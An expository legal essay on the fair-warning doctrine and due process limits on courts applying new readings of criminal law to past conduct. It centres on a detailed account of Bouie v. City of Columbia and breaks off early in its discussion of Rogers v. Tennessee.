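# Due process limits on unforeseeable judicial enlargement of criminal statutes

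## What fair warning means in criminal law

In American constitutional law, fair warning is the requirement that a person could have known, before acting, that the act was a crime. A legislature violates it most plainly when it passes a law that punishes what people did before the law existed, which the US Constitution expressly forbids. A court can produce much the same result through judicial enlargement, which means reading a criminal statute to cover more conduct than it did before. For example, a man might do something on Monday that a criminal statute, as everyone has so far read it, does not cover. On Friday, a court reads the same words more broadly and convicts him under them.

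The Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause bars states from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and it binds state courts as well as legislatures. Whether it allows a court to apply a new interpretation of criminal law to earlier conduct depends mostly on two U.S. Supreme Court decisions. *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), which arose from a sit-in at a drugstore, held that a state court violates the clause if it applies a new interpretation of a criminal statute that was "unexpected and indefensible" under the law as expressed before the conduct. *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001) held that the same test governs changes to judge-made criminal law. It also held that Tennessee's highest court did not violate due process when it abolished an old limit on murder liability and applied the change to the defendant whose case raised the issue.

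*Bouie* and *Rogers* differ on when a new ruling may apply to earlier conduct, not on whether courts may rewrite statutes by interpretation. In *Bouie*, the Court condemned applying a new reading of a statute to people who had acted before any court announced it. In *Rogers*, there was no text to rewrite because the Tennessee homicide statute never mentioned the old limit, and the Court did not approve of rewriting statutes.

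### The ban on retroactive criminal laws

The Ex Post Facto Clauses are two short prohibitions in Article I of the Constitution. Section 9 forbids Congress to pass an "ex post facto law", and section 10 forbids the states to do so. Neither section defines the phrase, which is Latin for something done after the fact. The standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Calder v. Bull*, decided in 1798. Justice Samuel Chase complained there that the prohibition, "naked and without explanation", meant nothing, and he supplied four categories of law that it covers:

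1. A law that makes an act criminal although it was innocent when done, and punishes it. Chase had in mind the Earl of Strafford, whose acts Parliament declared treason in 1641 although they had not been treason when he committed them.
2. A law that makes a crime greater than it was when committed. A statute that turned last year's manslaughters into murders would do this.
3. A law that raises the punishment for a crime already committed. A modern example is *Lynce v. Mathis*, which Krent, in *Should Bouie Be Buoyed?*, describes: Florida had granted prisoners credits towards early release, decided in 1992 to deny them to inmates guilty of certain serious crimes, and lost when it applied the change retroactively.
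4. A law that alters the rules of evidence so that less proof, or different proof, is enough to convict. Parliament did this to Sir John Fenwick in 1696, when it accepted one witness although the existing law required two.

The justices gave two reasons for the ban on ex post facto laws, and both recur in later cases. Justice Paterson took his from William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries* American lawyers of the time knew well. Blackstone wrote that a person could not foresee that a later law would make an innocent act criminal, and "had, therefore, no cause to abstain from it", which is the idea of fair warning without the name. Justice Chase was more concerned with the motives of those in power. He believed that the politicians who pushed such laws through Parliament had, with few exceptions, acted from ambition or personal malice, and that the ban was meant to keep American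 legislatures from doing the same.

Chase said the ban does not cover laws that soften the criminal law, since nobody suffers when a legislature pardons an old offence. He and his colleagues also excluded civil matters, so the Clause did not apply in *Calder*, where the dispute was over a will and no one faced punishment. A Connecticut probate court had refused to record the will, but the state legislature set that decree aside and ordered a new hearing. The probate court then approved the will, and a couple who would otherwise have inherited the property lost it.

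### Why the Clauses do not reach courts

Section 10 provides that no state shall "pass" an ex post facto law, and courts do not pass laws. Two justices already drew that conclusion in *Calder*. Connecticut's legislature had long granted new trials, which is a judge's job, so it was unclear whether it had acted as a legislature or as a court. Justices Iredell and Cushing each answered that this made no difference, and that the Constitution's ban did not apply if the act was judicial.

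The Court addressed this point directly in *Ross v. Oregon* (1913), whose facts resemble the Monday-and-Friday puzzle. Ross was one of the officers and directors of an Oregon bank that held money belonging to the state's school and university funds. The bank failed in November 1907 with almost $275,000 of that money missing. The directors had let it mix with the bank's other deposits and had used it to pay the bank's debts, rather than taking it for themselves. Under the older law this would not have been a crime, because the state would have been an ordinary creditor of the bank. But a statute that took effect in May 1907 had created a new kind of depository for state funds, and the Oregon Supreme Court interpreted it for the first time in Ross's case. The court held that money in such an account still belonged to the state, so the directors had converted state property and were guilty of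 larceny.

Ross argued that the statute could not reasonably bear this reading, and that convicting him on it amounted to an ex post facto law. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed his case for lack of jurisdiction. It wrote that the Ex Post Facto Clause "concerns the making of laws, not their construction by the courts". Both statutes were in force when Ross acted, and if the Oregon court had misread one of them, that was an error of state law that the U.S. Supreme Court could not review.

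The precedents supported that sentence a little less firmly than its confident tone suggests. The Court conceded that *Calder* and another early case, *Fletcher v. Peck*, had not depended on the question. The decisions that had, beginning with *Commercial Bank v. Buckingham*, concerned a neighbouring ban in section 10, on state laws that impair contracts. It was reasonable for the Court to extend their reasoning to the ex post facto ban, since the same verb governs both. The Court also made sure that a state could not avoid the ban by calling a law something else. A constitutional amendment, a town ordinance or an agency regulation counts as legislation if it lays down a new rule for the future.

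Two years later, in *Frank v. Mangum* (1915), Leo Frank complained that a Georgia court had ruled against him inconsistently with its own earlier decisions. According to the official headnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, the ban is "directed against legislative action only". A fuller copy of the headnote adds that the ban does not reach "erroneous or inconsistent decisions" of state courts. The headnote is the reporter's summary, not the judges' own words, but it matches *Ross*.

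By 1915, then, a defendant in Ross's position could not rely on the Ex Post Facto Clauses. The Court in *Ross* did not consider whether Ross could have foreseen the Oregon court's reading. That question falls under the Due Process Clause, whose wording does not single out legislatures.

### Why a ruling normally applies to the case that produced it

A legislature can easily avoid retroactivity by giving its new law a future starting date, but a court must judge events that have already happened. Borrowing from an earlier case, the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Ross* that a judge enforces liabilities on present or past facts, under laws "supposed already to exist", while a legislature changes conditions by making a rule for later use.

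Suppose a statute punishes theft from a "dwelling", someone steals from a houseboat, and no court has ever decided whether a houseboat is a dwelling. The first court to hear such a case must decide, and its ruling applies to this defendant as well as to later ones. If courts could settle doubtful points only for future cases, every defendant who raised a new one would go free, and judges would be making rules for people who were not before them.

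An older theory avoids the problem of retroactivity by holding that judges declare the law rather than make it. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Rogers*, drew on Blackstone and Francis Bacon to describe it. On this view, judges who abandon an earlier decision are correcting a mistake about what the law had been all along, so nothing changes retroactively. Few lawyers now accept this as a description of what judges do, and the *Rogers* majority declined to rely on it. The majority wrote that courts have always refined the law in deciding cases, whatever one calls that activity. Under either view, a judgment applies by default to the parties in the case, and *Bouie* is an exception.

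How badly a ruling can surprise someone depends on what it displaces. A statute is a text enacted by a legislature. A common-law rule is one that judges have made in deciding cases and that no statute contains. Both can apply to the same crime. Tennessee's statute defined criminal homicide as "the unlawful killing of another person", while the rule that the victim had to die within a year and a day of the injury came from judges. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow, and they are bound by the ground on which the judges decided it. Anything else the judges wrote is dictum, which was not needed for the result and which later courts are free to ignore.

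Courts sometimes give weight to dicta. Chase's four categories of ex post facto laws are dicta, as the majority in *Rogers* noted, because he listed them in a dispute over a will, which did not require a list of criminal laws. Courts have still repeated them for more than two centuries. But one reason the Court gave for letting Tennessee abolish the year-and-a-day rule retroactively was that the state's courts had mentioned the rule only in dicta.

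A gloss is an authoritative interpretation that settles what a text means without changing its words. For example, once a state's highest court has held that a houseboat is a dwelling, the statute still reads "dwelling", but someone who later steals from a houseboat can no longer claim they lacked fair warning that the statute covered it.

### The three strands of fair warning

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the fullest short account of the doctrine in *United States v. Lanier* (1997), a unanimous opinion by Justice Souter. David Lanier was the only chancery judge for two rural counties in Tennessee, and between 1989 and 1991 he sexually assaulted several women in his chambers. Federal prosecutors charged him under a Reconstruction-era civil-rights statute that makes it a crime to wilfully deprive a person of constitutional rights while acting under colour of law. The statute doesn't list the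 forbidden acts but relies on the Constitution, much of which is written in very broad language. Lanier was sentenced to 25 years in prison, but a federal appeals court threw out his convictions. It held that nobody could commit this crime unless the Supreme Court had already recognised the right in a case with "fundamentally similar" facts.

Before rejecting that standard, Souter sorted the earlier cases on fair warning into three strands.

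The vagueness doctrine bars the enforcement of a statute so unclear that people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The defect is in the text from the day the legislature enacts it. In more recent cases, the Court has added a second ground, that a statute is also too vague if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Court still uses the doctrine, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*, lists three decisions (*Johnson*, *Dimaya* and *Davis*) that struck down related federal provisions as vague. However, the legal scholar Joel Johnson (2023) argues that the two-part test "hardly explains the outcomes or rationales" of the Court's vagueness cases and gives little guidance for future ones.

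Lenity is the milder remedy because it leaves the statute in force. When a criminal statute is ambiguous, the court resolves the doubt in the defendant's favor and applies the statute only to conduct it clearly covers. In the houseboat example, a court that applied lenity and found "dwelling" truly ambiguous would acquit. Defendants cannot count on lenity, though. *Ad Hoc Constructions of Penal Statutes* (Johnson 2024) examines the forty-three cases in which the Supreme Court construed penal statutes from its 2013 Term through its 2022 Term. The Court tended to choose narrow readings, as lenity would recommend, and the parties routinely raised lenity in their briefs, but the Court never firmly relied on it. Its reasoning therefore gives lawyers little help in predicting whether the rule will apply.

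*Bouie* established the remaining strand. Courts may clarify an unclear statute by adding a gloss, which can give later defendants fair warning. But due process bars a court from applying a novel construction to conduct that neither the statute nor any earlier decision had "fairly disclosed to be within its scope". This problem can arise even when the text is precise, because it comes from a construction the court adopts after the defendant has acted.

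All three depend on what Souter called the touchstone, which is whether the statute, alone or as courts had construed it, made it "reasonably clear at the relevant time" that the conduct was criminal. The relevant time is when the defendant acted, so a court's interpretation helps the prosecution only if it came earlier. In a footnote, Souter added that fair warning also reflects the deference that courts owe the legislature, which has the power to define crimes. This justification does not depend on what defendants know. A judge who stretches a statute therefore wrongs the defendant by surprising him and also wrongly does the legislature's work.

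The "reasonably clear" standard is less demanding than the one the appeals court had applied. The U.S. Supreme Court held that lower-court decisions can also give fair warning, and that their facts need not match those of the case at hand. A broad rule can apply "with obvious clarity" to conduct that no court has considered. The opinion quotes a lower-court judge's observation that no one has ever sued welfare officials for selling foster children into slavery, but it does not follow that the first officials to do so would escape liability. More precision is required when an earlier decision has expressly left a question open, because a careful reader of the law then knows only that the question is unsettled. The justices did not decide whether Lanier himself had fair warning. They sent the case back for the appeals court to apply the right standard.

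## Bouie v. City of Columbia: a trespass statute stretched after a sit-in

*Bouie* arose from a lunch-counter protest in Columbia, South Carolina, on 14 March 1960. At about eleven in the morning, two Black college students, Simon Bouie and Talmadge Neal, both twenty, sat down in a booth in the restaurant department of Eckerd's Drug Store and waited to order. *Bouie v. City of Columbia Transcript of Record* (1963), from the archive of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, includes their testimony that Bouie attended Allen University and Neal attended Benedict College. Eckerd's sold medicines and cosmetics to customers of any race but served food only to white people.

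The city produced no evidence of any sign telling Black customers to keep out of the restaurant department. After the students had sat down, an employee put up a chain with a "no trespassing" sign on it. Neal remembered a salesman approaching with the chain and sign in his hands, which makes the timing a little closer, but he said the chain went up only once they were in the booth. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, neither side disputed that the students had received no notice before they sat.

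They sat reading for about fifteen minutes, and no one came to serve them. The manager, Guy Malone, called the police, then went to the booth with Shep Griffith, the city's Assistant Chief of Police. By Griffith's account, Malone told the students twice to leave. Griffith also told them to leave. Bouie asked "For what?", and Griffith answered that it was a breach of the peace. When Bouie still did not get up, Griffith lifted him out of the seat by the arm and arrested both men.

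Eleven days later the city recorder, John Rice, tried them without a jury. He convicted both of trespass and sentenced each to a $100 fine, with $24.50 suspended, or thirty days in jail. He convicted neither of them of breach of the peace, the offence Griffith had named. He also found Bouie guilty of resisting arrest, but the state's highest court later reversed that conviction because Bouie had only been slow to stand up.

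The trespass charge came under section 16-386 of the South Carolina Code, which dated from 1866 and punished "entry" on another person's land "after notice from the owner or tenant prohibiting such entry". The statute was plainly written with farms in mind, since it mentioned land where a "horse, mule, cow, hog or any other livestock" grazed before adding "any other lands". An owner could give notice to everyone by posting it in four conspicuous places on the borders of the land.

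As worded, section 16-386 required the owner to forbid entry before the defendant entered. Bouie and Neal walked into a shop that welcomed their business and sat down before anyone objected. After Malone told them to go, they made no further entry but only remained, which the section did not mention.

### How "entry" came to include staying

The South Carolina Supreme Court dealt with this difficulty in another sit-in case, *City of Charleston v. Mitchell* (1961). On 1 April 1960, twenty-four Black high-school students sat down at the lunch counter of the S.H. Kress variety store in Charleston. The store closed the counter, and the students sat there from about 10:45 a.m. until 4:30 p.m. By then the police had received a bomb report. The manager and the chief of police both told the students to leave, though nobody told them about the report, and the police arrested them when they stayed.

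Their lawyers argued that section 16-386 punished only entry after notice. The South Carolina court rejected this argument on 13 December 1961, 21 months after the sit-in at Eckerd's. It relied mainly on *State v. Clyburn* (1958), in which North Carolina's highest court had applied a similar statute to Black customers who would not leave the white section of an ice-cream shop. That statute covered anyone who went onto land after being forbidden to do so. The North Carolina judges had reasoned that "entry" was synonymous with "trespass", and that a person who stays against the owner's wishes is trespassing. They based this on their earlier decisions about a neighbouring statute on forcible entry. The South Carolina court adopted the same reasoning for its own statute.

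The court then quoted two South Carolina decisions, *State v. Williams* (1907) and *Shramek v. Walker* (1929). Under both, a visitor who refuses to leave when told becomes a trespasser, and the owner may use reasonable force to remove him. Neither concerned section 16-386, and the court cited none of its earlier decisions interpreting that section.

In the same opinion, the court reversed the Charleston students' convictions under a city ordinance against interfering with the police. They had been convicted because they ignored the chief's order to leave. The court consulted a legal encyclopaedia, found that to "interfere" means to do something active, and concluded that students who simply sat still had shown "merely inaction". This makes its reading of "entry" look odder still, because it counted the same sitting still as entering a building the students had entered almost six hours before.

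Two months after *Mitchell*, the same judges of the South Carolina Supreme Court affirmed the trespass convictions of Bouie and Neal in *City of Columbia v. Bouie* (1962). In their opinion, which LDF reprints in full, the judges did not discuss the word "entry" and wrote only that the testimony "amply supported" the charge.

The students' lawyers had also said little about the word. Their motions at trial, four grounds of appeal to the state supreme court and petition for a rehearing concerned racial discrimination, free expression and the sufficiency of the evidence. None of them contained the argument that won the case in the U.S. Supreme Court, that South Carolina had changed the meaning of the statute after the sit-in.

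### Brennan's argument

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions on 22 June 1964. Justice William Brennan wrote the opinion, and four colleagues joined it.

Justice Brennan began by accepting South Carolina's new reading of the statute. The students had argued that there was no evidence they had entered after notice, and that due process forbids a conviction without evidence. Brennan called this "persuasive but beside the point", because a state's highest court has the last word on what a state statute means. Once "entry" included staying, there was plenty of evidence, since both men admitted that they had stayed. Their better complaint was that the state was punishing them under a meaning the statute did not yet have on 14 March 1960, the day of the sit-in.

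The Court's earlier decisions on fair warning mostly concerned vague statutes, but Brennan thought section 16-386 was "admirably narrow and precise". He argued that this precision, though it was what the vagueness cases demanded, counted against the city. A reader of a vague statute at least learns that its coverage is uncertain, whereas someone who finds that his plans fall outside a precise one has "a false sense of security" and no reason to inquire further.

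If a town makes it an offence to park "inconsiderately", a driver who leaves her car half across the pavement knows she may be breaking the law. If the ordinance instead forbids parking on the north side of Main Street, a driver who parks on the south side has no reason to suspect that she is. A court that later holds that "north side" includes the south side treats her more unfairly than the vague ordinance would have, because that ordinance at least gave drivers some warning.

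Brennan also drew on the constitutional scholar Paul Freund. A court can often save a vague statute by interpreting it more narrowly, but Freund had pointed out that this guides only future conduct, because the defendant in the case at hand had to act without that interpretation. Brennan reasoned that an interpretation broadening a statute must also come too late to warn the defendant.

Brennan then quoted the first two of Justice Chase's categories of ex post facto laws from *Calder v. Bull* and said that when a court unforeseeably broadens a criminal statute and applies the new reading to past conduct, its ruling "operates precisely like an ex post facto law". If the Constitution forbids a state legislature to pass such a law, he wrote, "it must follow" that the Due Process Clause forbids a state supreme court to reach the same result by interpretation.

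This is the least argued step in the opinion. Brennan did not mention *Ross v. Oregon*, which had limited the Ex Post Facto Clause to legislation. His conclusion is compatible with *Ross* because he relied on the Due Process Clause, but due process could limit courts without limiting them in exactly the way the Ex Post Facto Clause limits legislatures. The Court later read this passage more narrowly in *Rogers*.

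*Ross* also raised a jurisdictional problem because the Court had said there that it could not review a state court's misreading of a state statute. Brennan answered by drawing on cases about procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court normally will not hear a federal claim if the state court rejected it on a sufficient ground of state law, such as a missed deadline. But it makes an exception when the state court unexpectedly applied a new procedural rule to the litigant, as in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). To apply the exception, the justices have to determine what state law was before the new rule.

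In *Bouie*, Brennan likewise saw the Court's task as deciding how South Carolina's law would have appeared to someone at an earlier date. The answer determined whether the state had respected a federal right. The Court was not correcting the state's view of its own statute, which he said was "of course valid for the future".

### The test and where it came from

Brennan took the wording of his test from the second edition of Jerome Hall's textbook *General Principles of Criminal Law* (1960). He first cited Hall for the principle that the criminal law must already have existed when the conduct occurred, and said it applied to courts as well as legislatures. He then stated the test using a phrase from Hall that later courts have quoted ever since. A court must not apply a construction retroactively if it is "unexpected and indefensible" when judged against the law "expressed" before the defendant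 acted.

The opinion does not define either adjective. "Unexpected" seems to be about whether anyone could have foreseen the new reading, and "indefensible" about whether the earlier law supports it. A reading could be unexpected but defensible if no lawyer had predicted it, yet it fit the text and the precedents quite well. Brennan did not need to say how a court should treat such a reading, because he thought the one in *Mitchell* was both unexpected and indefensible, and he used the same evidence to show each.

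The rest of the phrase is more definite. The court must compare the new reading with law already "expressed", which Brennan took to mean the statute, reported decisions and anything else a careful reader could have found. An interpretation that judges might have favoured privately in 1960 would not count.

Footnote 5 deals with testimony suggesting that the defendants expected to be arrested, which raises the question of what warning they might have lacked. At trial, the city attorney asked Neal whether he had gone to Eckerd's intending to be arrested. Neal refused to answer until his own lawyer asked the judge to make him, and then said yes. Bouie said "Oh, yes, if it took that", though he later denied having gone there to be arrested. The city attorney also questioned Neal about a meeting the day before, telling the judge that a concerted plan was "the essence of the trespass".

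Brennan answered that the defendants' expectations were "irrelevant". Whether a law gives fair warning depends on "the statute itself and the other pertinent law", not on an "ad hoc appraisal of the subjective expectations of particular defendants". Even if those expectations had mattered, he added, nothing in the record showed which crime the defendants expected to be arrested for, and the police in fact arrested them for breach of the peace.

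The footnote makes the test objective. Bouie and Neal did not have to show that they had looked up section 16-386, or that they would have left if they had known how a court would read it. By the same reasoning, a defendant's honest belief that his conduct was lawful does not help him if the statute and the cases plainly covered that conduct. Read with the footnote, Brennan's remark elsewhere in the opinion about "the appearance to the individual" of state law must mean how the law would have looked to an individual who consulted it, though the phrase alone might suggest a more personal test.

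### What the law looked like in March 1960

Most of the opinion applies the test, and the evidence in it is not all equally strong.

The opinion's strongest argument rests on the statute's text. Nothing in "entry . . . after notice" suggests what Brennan called the "different act" of remaining after a request to leave. He concluded that the statute's words gave the students "no warning whatever".

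Brennan then turned to the state's own cases. The legislature had enacted the statute 95 years before *Mitchell*, and in that time, he wrote, the South Carolina courts had "uniformly emphasized" that notice must come before entry. In *State v. Cockfield* (1867), the court said the language could bear only its ordinary meaning. In *State v. Green* (1892), the defendant was apparently already occupying the land when the owner told him to leave. The state prosecuted him for coming back later, although under the *Mitchell* reading it could have prosecuted him for staying.

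The ninety-five years of precedent are less decisive than they sound, because none of the decisions Brennan described had acquitted somebody on the ground that he merely stayed too long. The courts had repeated the notice-before-entry requirement in cases where nobody was asking them to extend it. Still, the city needed some earlier law that pointed towards its reading, and it could find none in nearly a century of decisions on this statute.

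The two South Carolina cases that *Mitchell* did cite concerned whether an occupier may use force against a visitor who refuses to leave. In *Shramek* a customer had sued a storekeeper for assault, and in *Williams* a man on trial for murder claimed that the victim had been a trespasser. Brennan thought it "one thing" to say that such a visitor may be put out or sued, and "quite another" to say that the state may punish him as a criminal. At common law a trespass was not a crime unless it involved a breach of the peace. In 1810 South Carolina's own court had overturned a conviction for forcible entry on the ground that the law does not criminally punish "a private injury of this nature".

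As for North Carolina, Brennan thought one state's decisions would rarely warn people that another state's statute "meant something quite different from what its words said". The North Carolina court could at least cite its own earlier cases, but South Carolina had none. Decisions from other states mostly favoured the students anyway. Alabama's highest court held in 1889 that a very similar statute required "a warning first, and an entry afterwards". Brennan cited decisions from New Jersey and Massachusetts to the same effect.

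Finally, Brennan considered a statute that the South Carolina legislature enacted on 16 May 1960, nine weeks after the sit-in. Section 16-388 made it a crime to refuse "to leave immediately upon being ordered or requested to do so". Brennan inferred that the legislators did not believe the old section already covered this.

Other evidence from that summer supports the same conclusion. A Camden ordinance of 27 June 1960, reproduced by American Legal Publishing, treats entering after a warning and refusing to leave as two separate ways of committing the offence. Courts and police began using the new state law almost at once. According to an appeal decision on the legal website Leagle (1962), a Rock Hill court convicted Arthur Hamm under it on 29 June. Another decision on Leagle concerns a sit-in in Greenville on 9 August, which also led to a charge under section 16-388.

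The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt or to make an existing prohibition easier to enforce. By its terms, the new section was "in addition to" the state's other trespass laws and did not replace them. Brennan took this as recognition that the old section dealt with something else, but the city could have argued that the wording allowed the two sections to overlap.

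Brennan's argument about the police was weaker. He noted that Griffith, while arresting Bouie, had told him he was committing a breach of the peace, and from this one officer's remark he concluded that "the South Carolina police" had not anticipated the new reading. The South Carolina Supreme Court recorded that in Charleston the chief of police swore an affidavit accusing the students at Kress of violating section 16-386 by refusing to leave. They were tried on 19 April 1960, so at least one senior police officer had adopted the *Mitchell* reading within three weeks of the Charleston sit-in and about twenty months before the court announced it.

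Brennan closed by saying that the rule had particular force because the students' conduct "cannot be deemed improper or immoral". This left some doubt about how much the rule would protect a less sympathetic defendant. He also quoted Chief Justice John Marshall's warning in *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820) against punishing an act that a statute does not list merely because it is as bad as those it lists.

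### Black's dissent

Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Justices Harlan and White. On fair warning, he pointed out that South Carolina's common law had long treated a guest who refuses to leave as a trespasser, citing *Shramek*, *Williams* and the 1817 decision *State v. Lazarus*. He could not believe that the students "or anyone else" had read the statute and thought that it allowed them to stay on someone's property over the owner's protest "without being guilty of trespass". In a footnote, he recalled their testimony about expecting arrest.

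This argument has more merit than Brennan allowed. Fair warning is supposed to protect ordinary people, who do not read decisions from 1867. But most of them know they are supposed to leave when a shopkeeper tells them to. On that view, the rule against staying after being told to leave gave better practical notice than the exact wording of section 16-386, which few people had read.

The trial record also supports Black's position. The recorder relied on *Shramek* and *Lazarus* when he convicted the students in March 1960, and the county judge, John Crews, relied on *Shramek* when he upheld the convictions in April 1961. Neither had *Mitchell* to follow. It is harder to call the reading unexpected if several local judges, a police chief and the city's lawyers all reached it separately.

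But all of them reached it after 14 March 1960, so they could not have warned the students. The two judges also did not explain how staying could be an "entry". Rice went straight from the owner's right to use force to his finding of guilt. Crews wrote that the defendants became "criminal trespassers" under section 15-909, the breach-of-the-peace law. When he turned to section 16-386, he discussed only whether a shop counted as "lands". He also said that the defendants were trespassers from the start because they had notice that the store would not serve Black customers. But the statute required notice from the owner "prohibiting such entry", and knowing that a restaurant will probably refuse to serve you is not the same as having notice not to enter.

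Black's argument depends on the word "trespass", which covers both a civil wrong and a crime. He was surely right that nobody would think the statute gave them permission to stay, but a criminal statute can leave conduct unpunished without permitting it. A tenant who stays after her lease ends is in the wrong, and her landlord can sue her and have her removed, but she has not necessarily committed a crime. The three cases Black cited all concerned the force an owner could use. He did not discuss the older decisions on section 16-386 or mention the statute of May 1960.

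When Bouie asked what he was doing wrong, Griffith, the policeman, named an offence of which no court ever convicted Bouie. This weakens the argument that the students were warned on the spot, before they committed the act for which the state punished them.

### The question the Court left alone

The students had gone to Eckerd's to protest against segregation, and their lawyers made a much broader argument than lack of fair warning. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone equal protection of the laws, but it does not apply to purely private discrimination. The lawyers argued that the discrimination stopped being private when police arrested and courts convicted Black customers to enforce a store's whites-only rule. They relied on *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), which held that state courts may not enforce private agreements to keep Black buyers out of a neighbourhood.

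The South Carolina courts had rejected this argument. Crews distinguished *Shelley* because it involved a willing seller and a willing buyer, while Eckerd's did not want to sell. In *Mitchell*, the state supreme court agreed with North Carolina that the courts were only providing a "neutral legal framework" in which owners of any race could protect their property. But when Griffith was asked at trial whether the only reason for calling the police was that the two men were Black and wanted service, he said, "Why certainly, I would think that would be the case."

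Because the students won on due process, Brennan wrote in a single sentence that the Court did "not reach" equal protection. The justices were divided on that question. In *Bell v. Maryland*, another sit-in case decided the same day, Chief Justice Warren and Justices Goldberg and Douglas were ready to hold that the Constitution itself entitled Black customers to service. Black, Harlan and White thought it did not, and Black repeated the point in *Bouie*, stressing that no law or official had required Eckerd's to turn anyone away. Brennan, Clark and Stewart preferred not to decide. Warren and Goldberg joined Brennan's opinion in *Bouie* but also stated their broader view. Douglas voted to reverse only on the broader view, so the fair-warning holding had five votes.

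The other sit-in cases of that day ended in much the same way. The Court sent *Bell* back to the Maryland courts because the state had outlawed this kind of discrimination since the convictions. It based its decisions in *Griffin v. Maryland* and *Robinson v. Florida* on the involvement of public officials or state regulations. It also reversed the convictions in *Barr v. City of Columbia*, where five defendants had received the same fines as Bouie and Neal for trespass and for breach of the peace, according to the state court's decision on Leagle (1961). *Mitchell v. City of Charleston* (1964) reverses the judgment against twenty-four students from Charleston in a single line, citing *Bouie*, with the same three justices dissenting.

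Fair warning was a narrow ground for the decision. It protected only people prosecuted under section 16-386 for sit-ins that took place before the new reading. Anyone who joined a sit-in after 16 May 1960 could still be charged under section 16-388, which expressly made refusing to leave a crime. A ruling on equal protection could have ended such prosecutions altogether, but Congress was close to doing this itself, which may be one reason the justices held back. The Civil Rights Act, which banned segregation in restaurants and other public accommodations, became law ten days after the decision.

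The reversal did not clear the students' records. According to the Carolina News & Reporter, Circuit Judge Robert Hood expunged them at a ceremony in Columbia on 25 October 2024, along with the records of the five men arrested at another drugstore the day after Bouie and Neal. The local solicitor, Byron Gipson, had petitioned for the order. Of the seven men, only Bouie and Charles Barr were still alive. In ABC News' *1960s civil rights protesters who staged historic sit-in finally have arrest records cleared*, Bouie recalled that for 53 years, when he was in trouble at home, his wife would threaten to go to the Richland County court because he had a case there.

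## Rogers v. Tennessee: abolishing the year-and-a-day rule after the stabbing

On 6 May 1994, Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery with a butcher knife, and one of the wounds reached Bowdery's heart. Surgeons in Memphis were repairing the damage when he went into cardiac arrest. They revived him, but the loss of oxygen had ended his higher brain functions. He remained in a coma until 7 August 1995, when he died of a kidney infection, a common complication in comatose patients. The county medical examiner testified that the stab wound had caused the death, and nobody disputed this.

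Prosecutors charged Rogers with premeditated first-degree murder, and the jury convicted him of second-degree murder. His appeal relied on the fifteen months between the stabbing and Bowdery's death. Under the common-law year-and-a-day rule, a killing counted as murder only if the victim died within a year and a day of the injury. That period ended on 7 May 1995, exactly three months before Bowdery died. Rogers therefore asked the courts to reduce his conviction to attempted murder.

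The students in *Bouie* could point to the word "entry" in the trespass statute and say that they had done something else. Rogers had no such text to rely on, because Tennessee's homicide statute set no time limit. Tennessee's highest court removed a limit that judges had placed on murder liability, so the same statutory words now covered a killing that they had not covered before.

### A rule from before modern medicine

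The Tennessee Supreme Court's *State of Tennessee v. Wilbert K. Rogers* (1999) traces the rule to thirteenth-century England, where it began as a filing deadline for the "appeal of death", a private action for murder that an interested party could bring. Those actions fell out of use, but by the eighteenth century courts had extended the deadline to public prosecutions.

The usual justification for the year-and-a-day rule is medical. When a victim died long after an injury, a thirteenth-century doctor could not show that the injury was the cause, so the law presumed a natural death. Courts have also pointed out that early English jurors had to decide from their own knowledge and could not hear expert testimony, even if a doctor could have established the cause of death. A few have suggested that the rule was meant to spare some defendants at a time when every homicide carried the death penalty.

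None of these reasons for the rule applied to Bowdery's death. A pathologist could tell the jury what had killed him, and Tennessee reserved the death penalty for first-degree murder. Advances in medicine had also made the rule slightly perverse. North Carolina's highest court thought it would be "incongruous" if doctors prevented a killer's conviction by keeping the victim alive longer. Michigan's highest court worried that someone might have to choose between turning off life support and letting the attacker escape a murder charge.

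The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a court could end the rule for a stabbing that had already happened. Rogers did not claim there was any good reason to keep the rule.

### How the Tennessee courts disagreed

The Tennessee Court of Criminal Appeals thought the legislature had ended the year-and-a-day rule with the Criminal Sentencing Reform Act of 1989. The Act abolished common-law defences, and the new code did not list the rule among its defences. The court had said this in *State v. Ruane* (1995) and repeated it in Rogers's case in 1997. On this view, his conviction did not apply a change in the law retroactively, since the Act had taken effect about five years before the stabbing.

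The Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 24 May 1999 but rejected that reasoning. It did not consider the rule a defence, because the rule prevented a murder prosecution entirely and was therefore "even more powerful than a defense". The state also argued that the Act abolished the rule by leaving it out of the definition of homicide. The court replied that the definition also left out causation, which the state conceded prosecutors still had to prove. The court also followed the ordinary practice of reading criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and concluded that the rule had survived the Act.

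The Tennessee Supreme Court then abolished the year-and-a-day rule. Rogers conceded that the court had the power to do so, but he asked it to leave the matter to the legislature, which could choose a new time limit, or at least to apply the change only to future cases. The court answered that courts had created the rule and had a special duty to discard their own obsolete doctrines. It saw no need for a new limit because prosecutors would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the injury caused the death.

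The Tennessee Supreme Court agreed with Rogers that the 1989 Act had not abolished the year-and-a-day rule, so the rule was still law when the jury convicted him of murder. The verdict was therefore wrong when the jury returned it, and the court could uphold it only by abolishing the rule on appeal and applying the change to his case.

On retroactivity, the court applied *Bouie* and found that the change was not "unexpected and indefensible". It added that the change did not let prosecutors convict on less proof (the fourth of Justice Chase's categories of ex post facto laws) or punish conduct that had been innocent (the first). These remarks do not address his second category, laws that make a crime greater than it was when committed, which fairly describes turning attempted murder into murder.

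### O'Connor's reading of Bouie

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed 5–4 on 14 May 2001. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the opinion, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices Kennedy, Souter and Ginsburg. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the main dissent.

Rogers based his argument on Brennan's statement in *Bouie* that if the Ex Post Facto Clause bars a legislature from passing a law, "it must follow" that due process bars a court from reaching the same result. Because the Tennessee legislature could not have abolished the rule for a past stabbing, Rogers argued, the Tennessee Supreme Court could not do so either.

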